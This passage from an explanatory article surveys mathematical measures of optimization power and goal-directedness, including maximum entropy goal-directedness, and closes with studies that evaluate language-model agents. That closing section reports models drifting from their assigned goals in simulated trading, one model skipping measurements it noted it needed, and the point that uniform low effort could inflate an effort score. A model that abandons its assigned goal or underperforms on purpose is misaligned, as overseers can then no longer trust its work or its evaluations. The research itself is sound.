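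MacDermott tried to eliminate the unit by taking a ratio. We measure each outcome's utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculate the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Minus the logarithm of this fraction does not change when we rescale u. MacDermott rejected the formula because it depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome is impossible, and said that adding a terrible but impossible outcome could make the value arbitrarily low.

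The dependence is real, but the formula does not behave in that way. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. The best has log₂(7/4) = 0.81 bits. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1000, the best has 1.58 bits, almost the same as in Yudkowsky's measure, because the differences among the three utilities are small compared with their distance from the new minimum. A more basic problem is that the second best of three outcomes always has zero bits, because the worst contributes nothing to the total. MacDermott had wanted the second best to count for more when it is nearly as good as the best.

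### Six requirements

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel turned from formulas to requirements, as Shannon had done for information. They looked for a function OP(p, q, u) of the default distribution p, the distribution q that an action achieves, and the utility function u, with six formal properties:

1. Continuity: small changes in p, q or u never make OP jump.
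2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying u by a positive number does not change OP.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to u does not change OP.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP is 0 if q and p have the same expected utility.
5. Strict monotonicity: of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher OP.
6. Convex-linearity: if an action produces q with probability λ and r otherwise, its OP is λ times that of q plus (1 − λ) times that of r.

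They also asked informally that the measure be "interesting and not weird", meaning that it should give insights that are hard to get directly from expected utility and should not depend on things like impossible outcomes.

The six requirements contradict each other unless we exclude utility functions that give every outcome the same score, which *Optimisation Measures* does not do. Suppose we shrink u toward zero. Scaling invariance keeps OP constant as u shrinks, but at u = 0 every outcome is equally good, so OP must be zero. By continuity, OP would then have to be zero everywhere, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

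Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the results of an action, fails three of the requirements. It is not continuous, because an outcome abruptly starts to count as "at least as good" as another when its utility rises to match. The three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 show the other two failures. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. An action that produces the best or the worst outcome with equal chances has an expected utility of 2 and (log₂ 3)/2 = 0.79 bits. The second action has more bits, even though it is worse than both the first and the default, which has an expected utility of 2.33. Leaving the default alone has 0.72 bits instead of the required zero.

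According to Proposition 1 of *Optimisation Measures*, only rescaled versions of expected utility meet all six requirements. The proof begins with convex-linearity. Every distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so

OP(p, q, u) = Σ q(x) f(x),

where f(x) is the value of OP when x is certain. Because of strict monotonicity, the average of f ranks distributions in the same order as expected utility does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then applies: two utility functions that rank all distributions alike can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. So f = au + b, with a positive. Since OP has to be zero when q = p, b must be −aE_p[u]. Writing s for 1/a gives

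OP(p, q, u) = (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / s(p, u).

The two invariance requirements mean that s doubles when u doubles and stays the same when we add a constant to u. Any continuous, positive s with these properties works.

One possible s is the gap between the best and the worst utility. OP is then the gain in expected utility as a fraction of that range. In the example, OP is 0.17 for the certain middle outcome and −0.08 for the gamble. (The post divides by the gap between two fixed outcomes instead, but this gap can be zero or negative.) A reader of MacDermott's first post suggested dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the default, provided it is not zero. The middle outcome is then 0.39 standard deviations above the default. Both versions rank the two actions correctly, but neither gives a result in bits.

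Alex Altair had earlier tried a formula that fails translation invariance. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair wanted the measure to have the same sign as the rate of change of expected utility. A constant positive value should also mean that expected utility grows exponentially, as it does when a process uses its gains to make further gains. The only candidate Altair found was the rate of change divided by the absolute value of expected utility. For a single step, a rise from 100 to 110 then has a value of 0.1, but adding 900 to every score reduces that value to 0.01. Altair speculated that utility might have a natural zero, at the point where an optimizer has no resources and cannot do anything. But we cannot find such a point from preferences alone, because they stay the same when we add a constant to every score.

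### How strong the evidence is

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that a measure with all six properties is probably uninteresting, and they considered this evidence against a theory of optimization modelled on Shannon's. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because requiring strict monotonicity and convex-linearity nearly amounts to assuming the result. A function that is linear in q and always increases with expected utility must be expected utility multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

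Shannon entropy would also fail the test. It is not linear, because the surprisal of an outcome depends on the distribution, even though the reason for requiring convex-linearity was that entropy averages surprisal over outcomes. If we pick at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, each coin has zero entropy but the result of the flip has 1 bit. Relative entropy is not linear either. The information measure that does pass is the average message length in a fixed code, which Wentworth's result already shows is expected utility in another form. The list of requirements also has no counterpart to the chain rule, which singles out Shannon entropy.

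A reader questioned strict monotonicity for another reason. Someone who wants as much income as possible can take a menial job or successfully rob a person at gunpoint. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity requires it to have the higher value, although the robbery may be much harder. One reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. These requirements describe success, which is a different quantity from difficulty, as both this example and the long search for a constant sequence of digits in discussions of Yudkowsky's measure show.

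*Optimisation Measures* also lists three reasons the whole project might be misguided. First, utility functions may already be the right concept, since they measure optimization directly, whereas probabilities do not directly measure information. Second, the right concept may involve only preference orderings, as Altair believes. Third, the analogy with Shannon may put form over substance, and progress may require a clear practical use to guide the definitions. The third reason is the most serious, because Shannon expected entropy's consequences to justify it, and the coding theorems did.

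### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. We start with a measure of disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world from the default, whether for better or worse. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that could have achieved an expected utility at least as high. With relative entropy as the measure of disturbance, this is

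min KL(p||r) over all distributions r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u].

An action that changes a great deal for a small benefit gets little credit, because a much smaller change would have been enough.

With two outcomes, each with a default probability of 1/2, suppose an action raises the probability of the better one to 0.8. The closest distribution that does as well is the achieved distribution itself, so the value is

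½ log₂(0.5/0.8) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.2) = 0.32 bits.

(With the two distributions in the opposite order, the relative entropy would be 0.28 bits.) The value rises steeply as the better outcome becomes more reliable:

| Probability of the better outcome | Least disturbance, bits | Expected optimization power, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the default) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.99 |
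| 0.999 | 3.98 | 0.999 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 |

The last value is infinite because any distribution that does as well must rule out the worse outcome, which the default allows. The same happens whenever an action guarantees the highest possible utility and the default does not. The measure therefore gives the same infinite value to a machine that always reaches the better of two boxes and one that always reaches the best of a million, while Yudkowsky's measure gives them 1 bit and about 20 bits.

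When an action lowers expected utility, the least disturbance is zero because the default already does better. For such cases, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a negative part, whose size is the smallest disturbance that would bring the world from its new state back to something as good as the default. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 is then −0.32 bits, which cancels the rise from 0.5 to 0.8. They intended this for accidental damage, and for deliberate harm they suggested using the smallest disturbance of the default that would make things at least as bad as the action did.

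Apart from extreme cases, such as certain outcomes and constant utilities, the combined measure meets every requirement except convex-linearity. It also ranks the two actions from the earlier example correctly. The distribution closest to the default that matches the expected utility of the certain middle outcome gives the outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. It is 0.14 bits from the default, so the middle outcome scores 0.14 bits, while the gamble between the best and worst outcomes scores −0.02 bits.

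Statisticians already used the same minimum for other purposes. Belomestny, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums*, define it for any function on a finite set, and we get Garrabrant's measure by taking the function to be u. A formula in Shekhar and Agrawal (2026), *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints*, makes it easy to calculate. Instead of searching through distributions, we can search for a single number η. If c is the expected utility to match, and c is above the default, the least disturbance is

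D = max Σ p(x) log(1 + η(c − u(x))),

where η can be any number from zero up to the point at which one of the brackets would become negative. For the certain middle outcome, c is 3 and the best η is 1/3. The brackets are then 2, 1 and 2/3, and the average of their logarithms is 0.14 bits.

Shekhar and Agrawal also give the quantity a statistical meaning that carries over to optimization. Suppose an observer repeatedly watches the default process to test the claim that its average utility is at least c, and wants at most a 1% chance of rejecting the claim if it is true. If the claim is false, the observer needs at least log(100)/D observations on average to reject it. For a fair coin and a claimed average of 0.8, this is 6.64/0.32, or about 21 tosses. Good tests approach this limit as the permitted error gets smaller. The least disturbance is therefore the fastest rate at which evidence can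 show that the default does worse than the optimizer. This also explains the infinite values, because a single failure refutes the claim that a process always succeeds.

Belomestny and colleagues describe a Bayesian version. If the observed frequencies stay close to p, the probability that the true average is at least c shrinks roughly as 2^(−nD) after n observations. For a coin that keeps landing heads half the time, every hundred tosses make an underlying heads probability of 0.8 or more about 2^32 times less likely. *Optimisation Measures* does not mention these results, but they partly answer the third doubt it raises, because they show that the measure describes the best possible performance on a task.

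MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compared Garrabrant's measure to a notion of entropy without a notion of information. Shannon's theory assigns each outcome a number of bits, and entropy is their average. Yudkowsky's measure also assigns bits to each outcome, but Garrabrant's applies only to whole distributions. Suppose one action leads to the better of two outcomes with probability 0.7, and another does so with probability 0.9. Their values are 0.13 and 0.74 bits, which average 0.43. Choosing between the actions at random gives a probability of 0.8 but a value of only 0.32 bits, so averaging fixed scores for the two outcomes cannot produce all three values. For improvements, the value of a random mixture never exceeds the average of the values of its parts. This property is called convexity, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggested it as a possible replacement for convex-linearity.

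### Adding up several events

Shannon's information adds over independent events, and *Optimisation Measures* leaves open what the corresponding rule for optimization should be. One of its suggestions is that the value of going from p₁ to p₃ should equal the sum of the values of going from p₁ to p₂ and from p₂ to p₃. The least-disturbance measure does not obey this rule. Raising the probability of the better outcome from 0.5 to 0.8 has a value of 0.32 bits and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 has a value of 0.06, but raising it directly from 0.5 to 0.9 has a value of 0.74. Ten equal steps from 0.5 to 0.9 add up to only 0.06 bits, and the total approaches zero as the steps get smaller, so a process that improves the world gradually would seem to do almost no optimization.

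Some measures do obey the rule. They have to give each distribution a score and subtract the score of the starting point from that of the end point. With the utility range as its unit, the gain in expected utility has this form. So does

log₂((u_max − E_p[u]) / (u_max − E_q[u])),

where u_max is the highest possible utility and the default falls short of it. This gives one bit each time the remaining shortfall halves. The step from 0.5 to 0.8 has a value of 1.32 bits, the step from 0.8 to 0.9 has 1 bit, and the two together have 2.32. The formula also meets both invariance requirements, strict monotonicity and the requirement of zero for unchanged expected utility. Additivity over steps is therefore possible without convex-linearity, but it does not single out one measure.

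For independent systems, the joint value can be less than the sum of the separate values. Suppose two fair coins are changed so that each lands heads with probability 0.8, and the total utility is the number of heads. Each change has a value of 0.32 bits separately, which makes 0.64 together, but the least disturbance for the pair is 0.58 bits. A distribution in which the coins are slightly correlated also gives 1.6 heads on average and is closer to the default than independent coins are. The joint value can never exceed the sum, because combining the best distribution for each system independently always reaches the required expected utility, and the relative entropies of independent parts add.

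No measure can add over independent systems with summed utilities if it also satisfies scaling invariance and strict monotonicity and is zero when expected utility is unchanged. Suppose an action raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.8 on one coin and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 on a second. If heads on either coin is worth 1, expected utility rises by 0.1, so the measure must be positive for the two coins together. If heads on the second coin is worth 2 instead, expected utility falls by 0.1, so the measure must be negative. But the first coin is the same in both cases, and scaling invariance gives the second coin the same score in both, so the sum of their scores cannot change from positive to negative. Any rule for combining independent systems must therefore account for how much each system's utility counts toward the total, and bits that do not depend on the unit of utility leave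 that information out.

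## Maximum entropy goal-directedness in causal models

The measures described so far score outcomes. Another approach is to test whether assuming a goal helps predict a system's actions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing mental states such as goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what it does. On this view, "the mouse wants the cheese" is a fair description if it helps us predict where the mouse will go, whatever happens inside the mouse. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions if we assume that the system pursues a given utility function with some degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible.

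In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese to the left or to the right, each with probability 1/2. The mouse sees where the cheese is, goes left or right, and either gets the cheese or does not.

### Causal influence diagrams and causal entropy

Calculating MEG requires a model of what the system can affect, in this case a causal Bayesian network. The network consists of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, without loops. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its direct causes, called its parents. The mouse's network has three variables: the side the cheese is on (S), the direction the mouse takes (D), and whether it gets the cheese (T). Arrows run from S to D and from both S and D to T. Because the arrows stand for causes, we can calculate what would happen if someone intervened, for example by pushing the mouse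 to the left regardless of where the cheese is.

A causal influence diagram marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities, which sum to the utility function. The diagram doesn't specify the probabilities of the decisions, so a policy has to supply them. To test the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese, we mark D as a decision and add a utility variable that equals 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. This utility is part of our hypothesis and need not correspond to anything in the mouse.

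We then need to know what a mouse with this goal would do. Predicting that it always gets the cheese would be too strict, because a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis. Jaynes's maximum entropy principle gives a milder prediction, the most random policy that reaches a given expected utility. The entropy in question is causal entropy, from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, who wanted to apply the principle when information arrives step by step:

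H(π) = Σ E_π[−log π(D | parents of D)], summed over the decisions D.

Causal entropy is the average surprisal of each decision to someone who knows what the agent knows at that moment. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that the word "causal" rules out using information from the future. This matters because later events often reveal earlier actions. For example, if we know that the mouse ended up on the left, its choice of direction has zero entropy.

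Causal entropy also leaves out the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy of a sequence of events into the environment's contribution and the causal entropy of the actions, and recommend using only the causal entropy when the environment is random. Suppose a machine has two levers. One always drops a ball into box 8, and the other drops it into one of eight boxes at random. If we maximize the entropy of lever and box together, the model pulls the random lever with probability 8/9, only because its results are more varied. If we maximize causal entropy, the probability is 1/2. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's contribution "bonus entropy" and warns that it would draw a model toward the most unpredictable places.

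### Building the measure

The calculation starts with every expected utility that some policy can attain. For the mouse, these range from −1 (it never gets the cheese) to 1 (it always does), and a mouse that moves at random has 0. For each value, we find, among the policies that attain it, the one with the highest causal entropy. An expected utility of 0.6, for example, requires the mouse to get the cheese 80% of the time, and the most random way to do this is to go toward the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on. Because these values cover every level of competence, a system does not have to be optimal to count as goal-directed.

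We then use each of these policies as a model of the real mouse and calculate the average log probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves. Finally, we subtract the score of a model that gives every action the same probability, and keep the best result:

MEG(π) = max E_π[Σ (log m(D | parents of D) − log(1/n_D))].

Here m can be any of the maximum entropy policies, and n_D is the number of actions available at decision D.

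A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (The paper labels the best model with 0.8, which is the probability of success, not the expected utility.) The best model also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, and it scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 nats. A model that chooses at random scores ln(1/2) = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. At predicting this mouse, a model that succeeds 90% of the time would be only 0.15 nats better than chance, and one that succeeds 60% of the time only 0.10 nats better. If the mouse always gets the cheese, MEG is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

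For a single decision, the maximum entropy policies have the usual exponential form, with the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's expected utility. MacDermott and colleagues call β the rationality parameter, and for the 80% mouse it is ln 2.

We can read the result as evidence for the best goal-directed model over random movement. Each trip of the 80% mouse provides 0.28 bits on average, so ten trips provide 2.8 bits, or odds of about 7 to 1.

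### Properties

MEG does not depend on the unit or zero point of utility, both of which caused trouble for earlier formulas. If we double every utility, the attainable values also double, but the most random policy that achieves each one stays the same, and the best-fitting β is halved.

MacDermott and colleagues adapted a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behavior. The original method starts with a list of features, such as "has cheese" or "is near a cat", and finds the most random policy that matches the observed average of each feature. The feature weights then define the utility function, which has to be linear in the features. If we used the same formula with our own utility function and fixed β at 1, the predictive score would depend on the scale of the utilities, a problem that maximum entropy goal-directedness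 avoids. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the score would be −0.13 nats with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2, although the goal is the same.

MEG is never negative, since acting at random is always one of the models. It is at most the sum of log n_D over all decisions, the score of a perfect prediction. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy. If several policies are optimal, MEG is lower, because success is more likely to happen by chance. For example, if a machine with eight settings, one for each of eight boxes, always chooses box 8, MEG is 3 bits for the goal of reaching box 8 but 1 bit for the goal of reaching any box from 5 to 8.

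MEG is zero if a system cannot affect the utility function, because every policy has the same expected utility and the only maximum entropy policy is the random one. For example, a mouse cannot be goal-directed toward tomorrow's weather, however regular its movements are.

MEG scores thwarting a goal as highly as pursuing it. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues think this is appropriate because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. They add that anyone who disagrees can make MEG negative whenever a policy does worse than random.

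### When we do not know the goal

We may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. In the paper's example, a content recommender might be trying to influence what its users like, but we don't know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest value. The class can be all utility functions over chosen target variables. For the mouse and the variable T, there are few options to search, because the mouse can only prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent.

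The targets must include something that the decisions affect, but they can also include other things. Suppose someone randomly tells a trained mouse to fetch the cheese or leave it, and the mouse always obeys. It gets the cheese half the time, so MEG with respect to T alone is zero. If we include the instruction among the targets, a utility function that rewards obedience lets us predict every move, and MEG is 1 bit.

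A theorem connects distant goals with nearer ones. Suppose that the decisions D can affect a distant variable T only through some variables S in between, so that once we know S, the decisions give no further information about T. Then MEG with respect to S is at least as high as MEG with respect to T. The proof translates any utility function over T into one over S:

u_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) u_T(t).

Every policy has the same expected utility under u_S as under u_T, so the maximum entropy policies for u_T are also maximum entropy policies for u_S, and a larger set of models cannot make the best prediction worse. In the eight-box example, if the only distant effect is a light that turns on when the ball is in boxes 5 to 8, a machine that always chooses box 8 has 1 bit of goal-directedness with respect to the light and 3 bits with respect to the box.

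MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate variables pseudo-terminal goals because, to an observer, they look just like things the agent wants for their own sake. In their words, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. The condition matters because if T also depends on other things the agent can observe, the agent may want S to take different values on different occasions, and need not look goal-directed about S at all.

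### Calculating MEG

The paper gives algorithms for Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts repeatedly, observes the current state each time, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The maximum entropy policies again have an exponential form, but Q now has to include the future. We calculate it backwards. At the last step, Q is the expected utility of the action. At each earlier step, it is the expected utility at that step plus the "soft value" of the next state,

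V = (1/β) log Σ e^(βQ), summed over the actions available there.

When β is large and positive, this is close to the Q of the best action.

Only β remains to be found. The slope of the predictive score as β changes is simply

E_π[U] − E_β[U],

the expected utility of the real policy minus that of the model. If the real system does better than the model, we increase β, and if it does worse, we reduce it. The score has a single peak, so this procedure finds it. When the real policy is optimal, β keeps growing without limit but the score still approaches the correct finite value.

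If the utility function is unknown, we can represent it with a neural network and optimize it together with β. The search may get stuck in a local optimum, so it only gives a lower bound on MEG.

If we have records of behavior but not the policy, we can estimate goal-directedness by averaging over the recorded sequences. This estimate is too high on average when records are short, because we choose β to fit the same data, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. Suppose a mouse that moves at random makes two trips. Half the time, it goes toward the cheese on both trips or away from it on both, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0, so the average is 0.5 bits although the true value is 0. The error shrinks as the record gets longer.

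### Only expected utility counts

The slope is zero at the peak, so the best model has exactly the same expected utility as the real policy. The paper does not draw this conclusion from the slope formula. We can use the standard duality between maximum entropy and maximum likelihood to work out what this equality implies.

For a single decision, the log probability that the model gives to an action is βQ − log Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The average under the real policy is

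βE_π[U] − E[log Z].

The second term depends only on the situation the agent faces, which its policy cannot change. With several decisions, each log probability is β times the difference between the action's Q-value and the state's soft value. When we add these differences along a sequence, the soft values of every state after the first cancel on average. This leaves β times the expected utility, minus β times the soft value of the first state, which comes before any decision. In both cases, the real policy affects the score only through its expected utility.

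Now let m be the maximum entropy policy with the same expected utility as π. The model m predicts π exactly as well as it predicts itself, with an average score of −H(m), so

MEG(π) = Σ log n_D − H(m) = min KL(r||uniform policy) over all policies r with E_r[U] = E_π[U].

The last step holds because the relative entropy of any policy from the uniform one is Σ log n_D minus its causal entropy, and m has the highest causal entropy of all the policies that qualify. MEG for a known utility function is therefore the least departure from random behavior that would achieve the same expected utility. (Garrabrant's least-disturbance measure is similar, but it applies to outcomes and puts the two distributions in the opposite order.)

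A mouse that always gets the cheese when the cheese is on the right, but only 60% of the time when it is on the left, succeeds 80% of the time overall. Its MEG is therefore 0.28 bits, the same as for a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides. Its behavior differs from random movement by 0.51 bits, and the goal does not explain the other 0.24 bits (figures are rounded). A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable but has a MEG of zero, because it gets the cheese as often as a mouse that moves at random.

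For policies that do better than chance, known-utility MEG always increases with expected utility, so in any one decision problem it ranks them in the same order as expected utility does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) criticizes measures like this one for equating goal-directedness with performance and ignoring differences in ability. The derivation shows that this criticism is correct when the utility function is known. A mouse with a cold that tries hard and gets the cheese 80% of the time has the same MEG as a mouse with a perfect sense of smell that gets it equally often because it doesn't always try. The criticism has less force when the goal is unknown, because the utility function that fits best can differ from one policy to another.

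### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. For the unknown-utility version, they used a small neural network that assigns a utility to each state.

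One experiment replaced a fraction of the optimal policy's moves with random ones. The other used only optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three or four.

| Policy | MEG, known utility (nats) | MEG, unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
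| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random moves | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both versions fall almost to zero as the moves become more random. When one move in ten is random, the known-utility version has already fallen from 37.8 to 2.4, probably because it depends only on expected utility, which a slip near a cliff greatly reduces. The unknown-utility version falls only to 26.1, because the agent still follows a recognizable route that other utility functions can predict.

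As the goal gets larger, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. Known-utility MEG therefore falls at first, but it rises again from 16.8 to 18.9 for the largest goal. The paper's summary describes a steady decline and omits this rise. Unknown-utility MEG stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's behavior better than its actual reward does. With a goal of one square, the unknown-utility figure is lower than the known-utility one. A complete search over utility functions that include the true reward would give a figure at least as high, so the search evidently stopped short of the best answer. These small experiments in a single grid show that the algorithms run and behave roughly as expected, but not that they would work on anything complicated.

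### Limits

The choice of variables affects MEG more than anything else. The mouse that always goes left has 0 bits with respect to the cheese, but 1 bit with respect to its own direction of travel. Any deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. They leave actions out of the targets, and mention a penalty on complex utility functions as an alternative. MEG can also miss a strong goal if we did not measure the relevant variable. They conclude that a low MEG means a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there is none.

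MEG also describes behavior only in the situations that a system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may score very differently because they lead to different parts of the environment. For the same reason, MEG cannot distinguish a real goal from something that usually accompanies it. If cheese is the only yellow object a mouse encounters, its score will be the same whether it follows the smell of cheese or the color yellow.

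An earlier method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which inspired MEG, identifies an agent as something that adapts its behavior when the workings of its environment change. However, it gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that answer depends on which variables the modeler labels as "mechanisms". The same mouse counts as an agent in one version of the diagram and not in another. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might combine the advantages of both methods, but they leave this for later work.

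Maximum entropy goal-directedness is also hard to calculate. The calculation requires being able to run other policies in the environment, so passive observation isn't enough, and it may be infeasible when there are very many states.

### Is there a fact about what the mouse wants?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective. One of its examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. The paper argues that wandering at random is then as good a way as any to pursue cheese, so every mouse is perfectly goal-directed toward it. The paper acknowledges that MEG is zero in this case, but replies that zero is also the highest value any behavior could have there. That would be a problem if MEG were a percentage of the maximum possible, but it is an amount of evidence, and zero is the right answer when no behavior could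 provide any.

They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's choice still affects which path it takes, and they doubt whether the theorem about causal influence applies. The theorem isn't needed, because all policies have the same expected utility, so it follows directly from the definition that MEG is zero. If the utility function also covers the route into the black hole, MEG can be positive, which seems reasonable, since a mouse might care about the route.

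Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Changing the environment can partly separate these goals. Suppose there are four doors, with brie behind one, cheddar behind another and nothing behind the other two. A mouse that chooses the two cheeses equally often has 1 bit for the goal "any cheese" and 0.21 bits for the goal "brie". A mouse that always chooses brie has 1 bit for "any cheese" and 2 bits for "brie". MEG can therefore distinguish the two goals in this environment, but if brie were the only cheese available, neither MEG nor any other measure based on behavior alone could do so. No finite set of experiments will settle exactly what the mouse wants, because there are always more distinctions to draw, such as whether it would accept cream cheese or legal ownership of the cheese.

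Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, which depends on what it expects the first to do, so the diagram contains loops. Game theory's methods for such cases take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows, which makes it hard to work out what two perfectly rational mice would do. To calculate MEG for one mouse, however, we can treat the other's actual policy as part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld. The result is valid only for that opponent, and may change if the opponent learns.

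Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from all this that a measure of goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and a modeling framework, not a property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues largely agree, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But a relative quantity need not be a matter of opinion. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, and everyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed. Similarly, once we have fixed the variables, the class of utility functions and the environment, the mouse's behavior determines MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if their assumptions are made clear, though they would rather study how goal-directed behavior arises in simulations with many agents. Their strongest point is the practical one that two researchers who choose different variables may get very different numbers,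 and the definition of MEG provides no way to decide whose choice was better.

### How researchers test language models

Evaluations of language model agents in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used other measures. To separate effort from ability, Everitt and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the model's abilities − random result).

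If random play builds a 15 cm tower, a model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and the model builds 17 cm, the value is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) ≈ 0.67. Like MEG, the value does not depend on the unit or zero point used to measure the result, but it is a fraction, whereas MEG is measured in bits.

The tasks used virtual blocks. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block as often as it liked with an instrument that was accurate to about 10%. To estimate a model's ability, the researchers gave it only the measuring task, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall a tower it would build with errors of that size. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should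 probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of each model. But it assumes that models put more effort into small tasks than into large ones. A model that put equally little effort into both would appear to lack ability and would get the highest score for effort.

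Other researchers measure whether a model keeps to a goal over time. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had models trade simulated stocks through contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), and every model drifted somewhat from its assigned goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They scored drift from 0, with all the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, to 1, with all of it in stocks that serve a competing goal. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at practically zero for 30 steps, even when messages urged it to change course. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. Because the experimenters assign the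 goal, drift is easy to interpret, but measuring it cannot reveal a goal that nobody assigned.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, stay closer to information theory. They ask whether a model's mistakes are consistent, as they would be if it pursued the wrong goal, or just erratic. They run a model many times on the same question and form a kind of average f̄ of its answer probabilities f, by averaging the logarithms and rescaling. If y puts all the probability on the correct answer, the average error splits exactly into two relative entropies:

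average error = KL(y||f̄) + average of KL(f̄||f).

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 in half of its runs and 0.2 in the other half. The average f̄ gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the bias is 1 bit. The variance is 0.32 bits, or 24% of the total error. This share, called error-incoherence, is zero for a model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2.

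In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is a large extrapolation from exam questions and coding tasks. The measure also can't establish that a model has a goal, because a model that makes the same arithmetic mistake every time counts as perfectly coherent.

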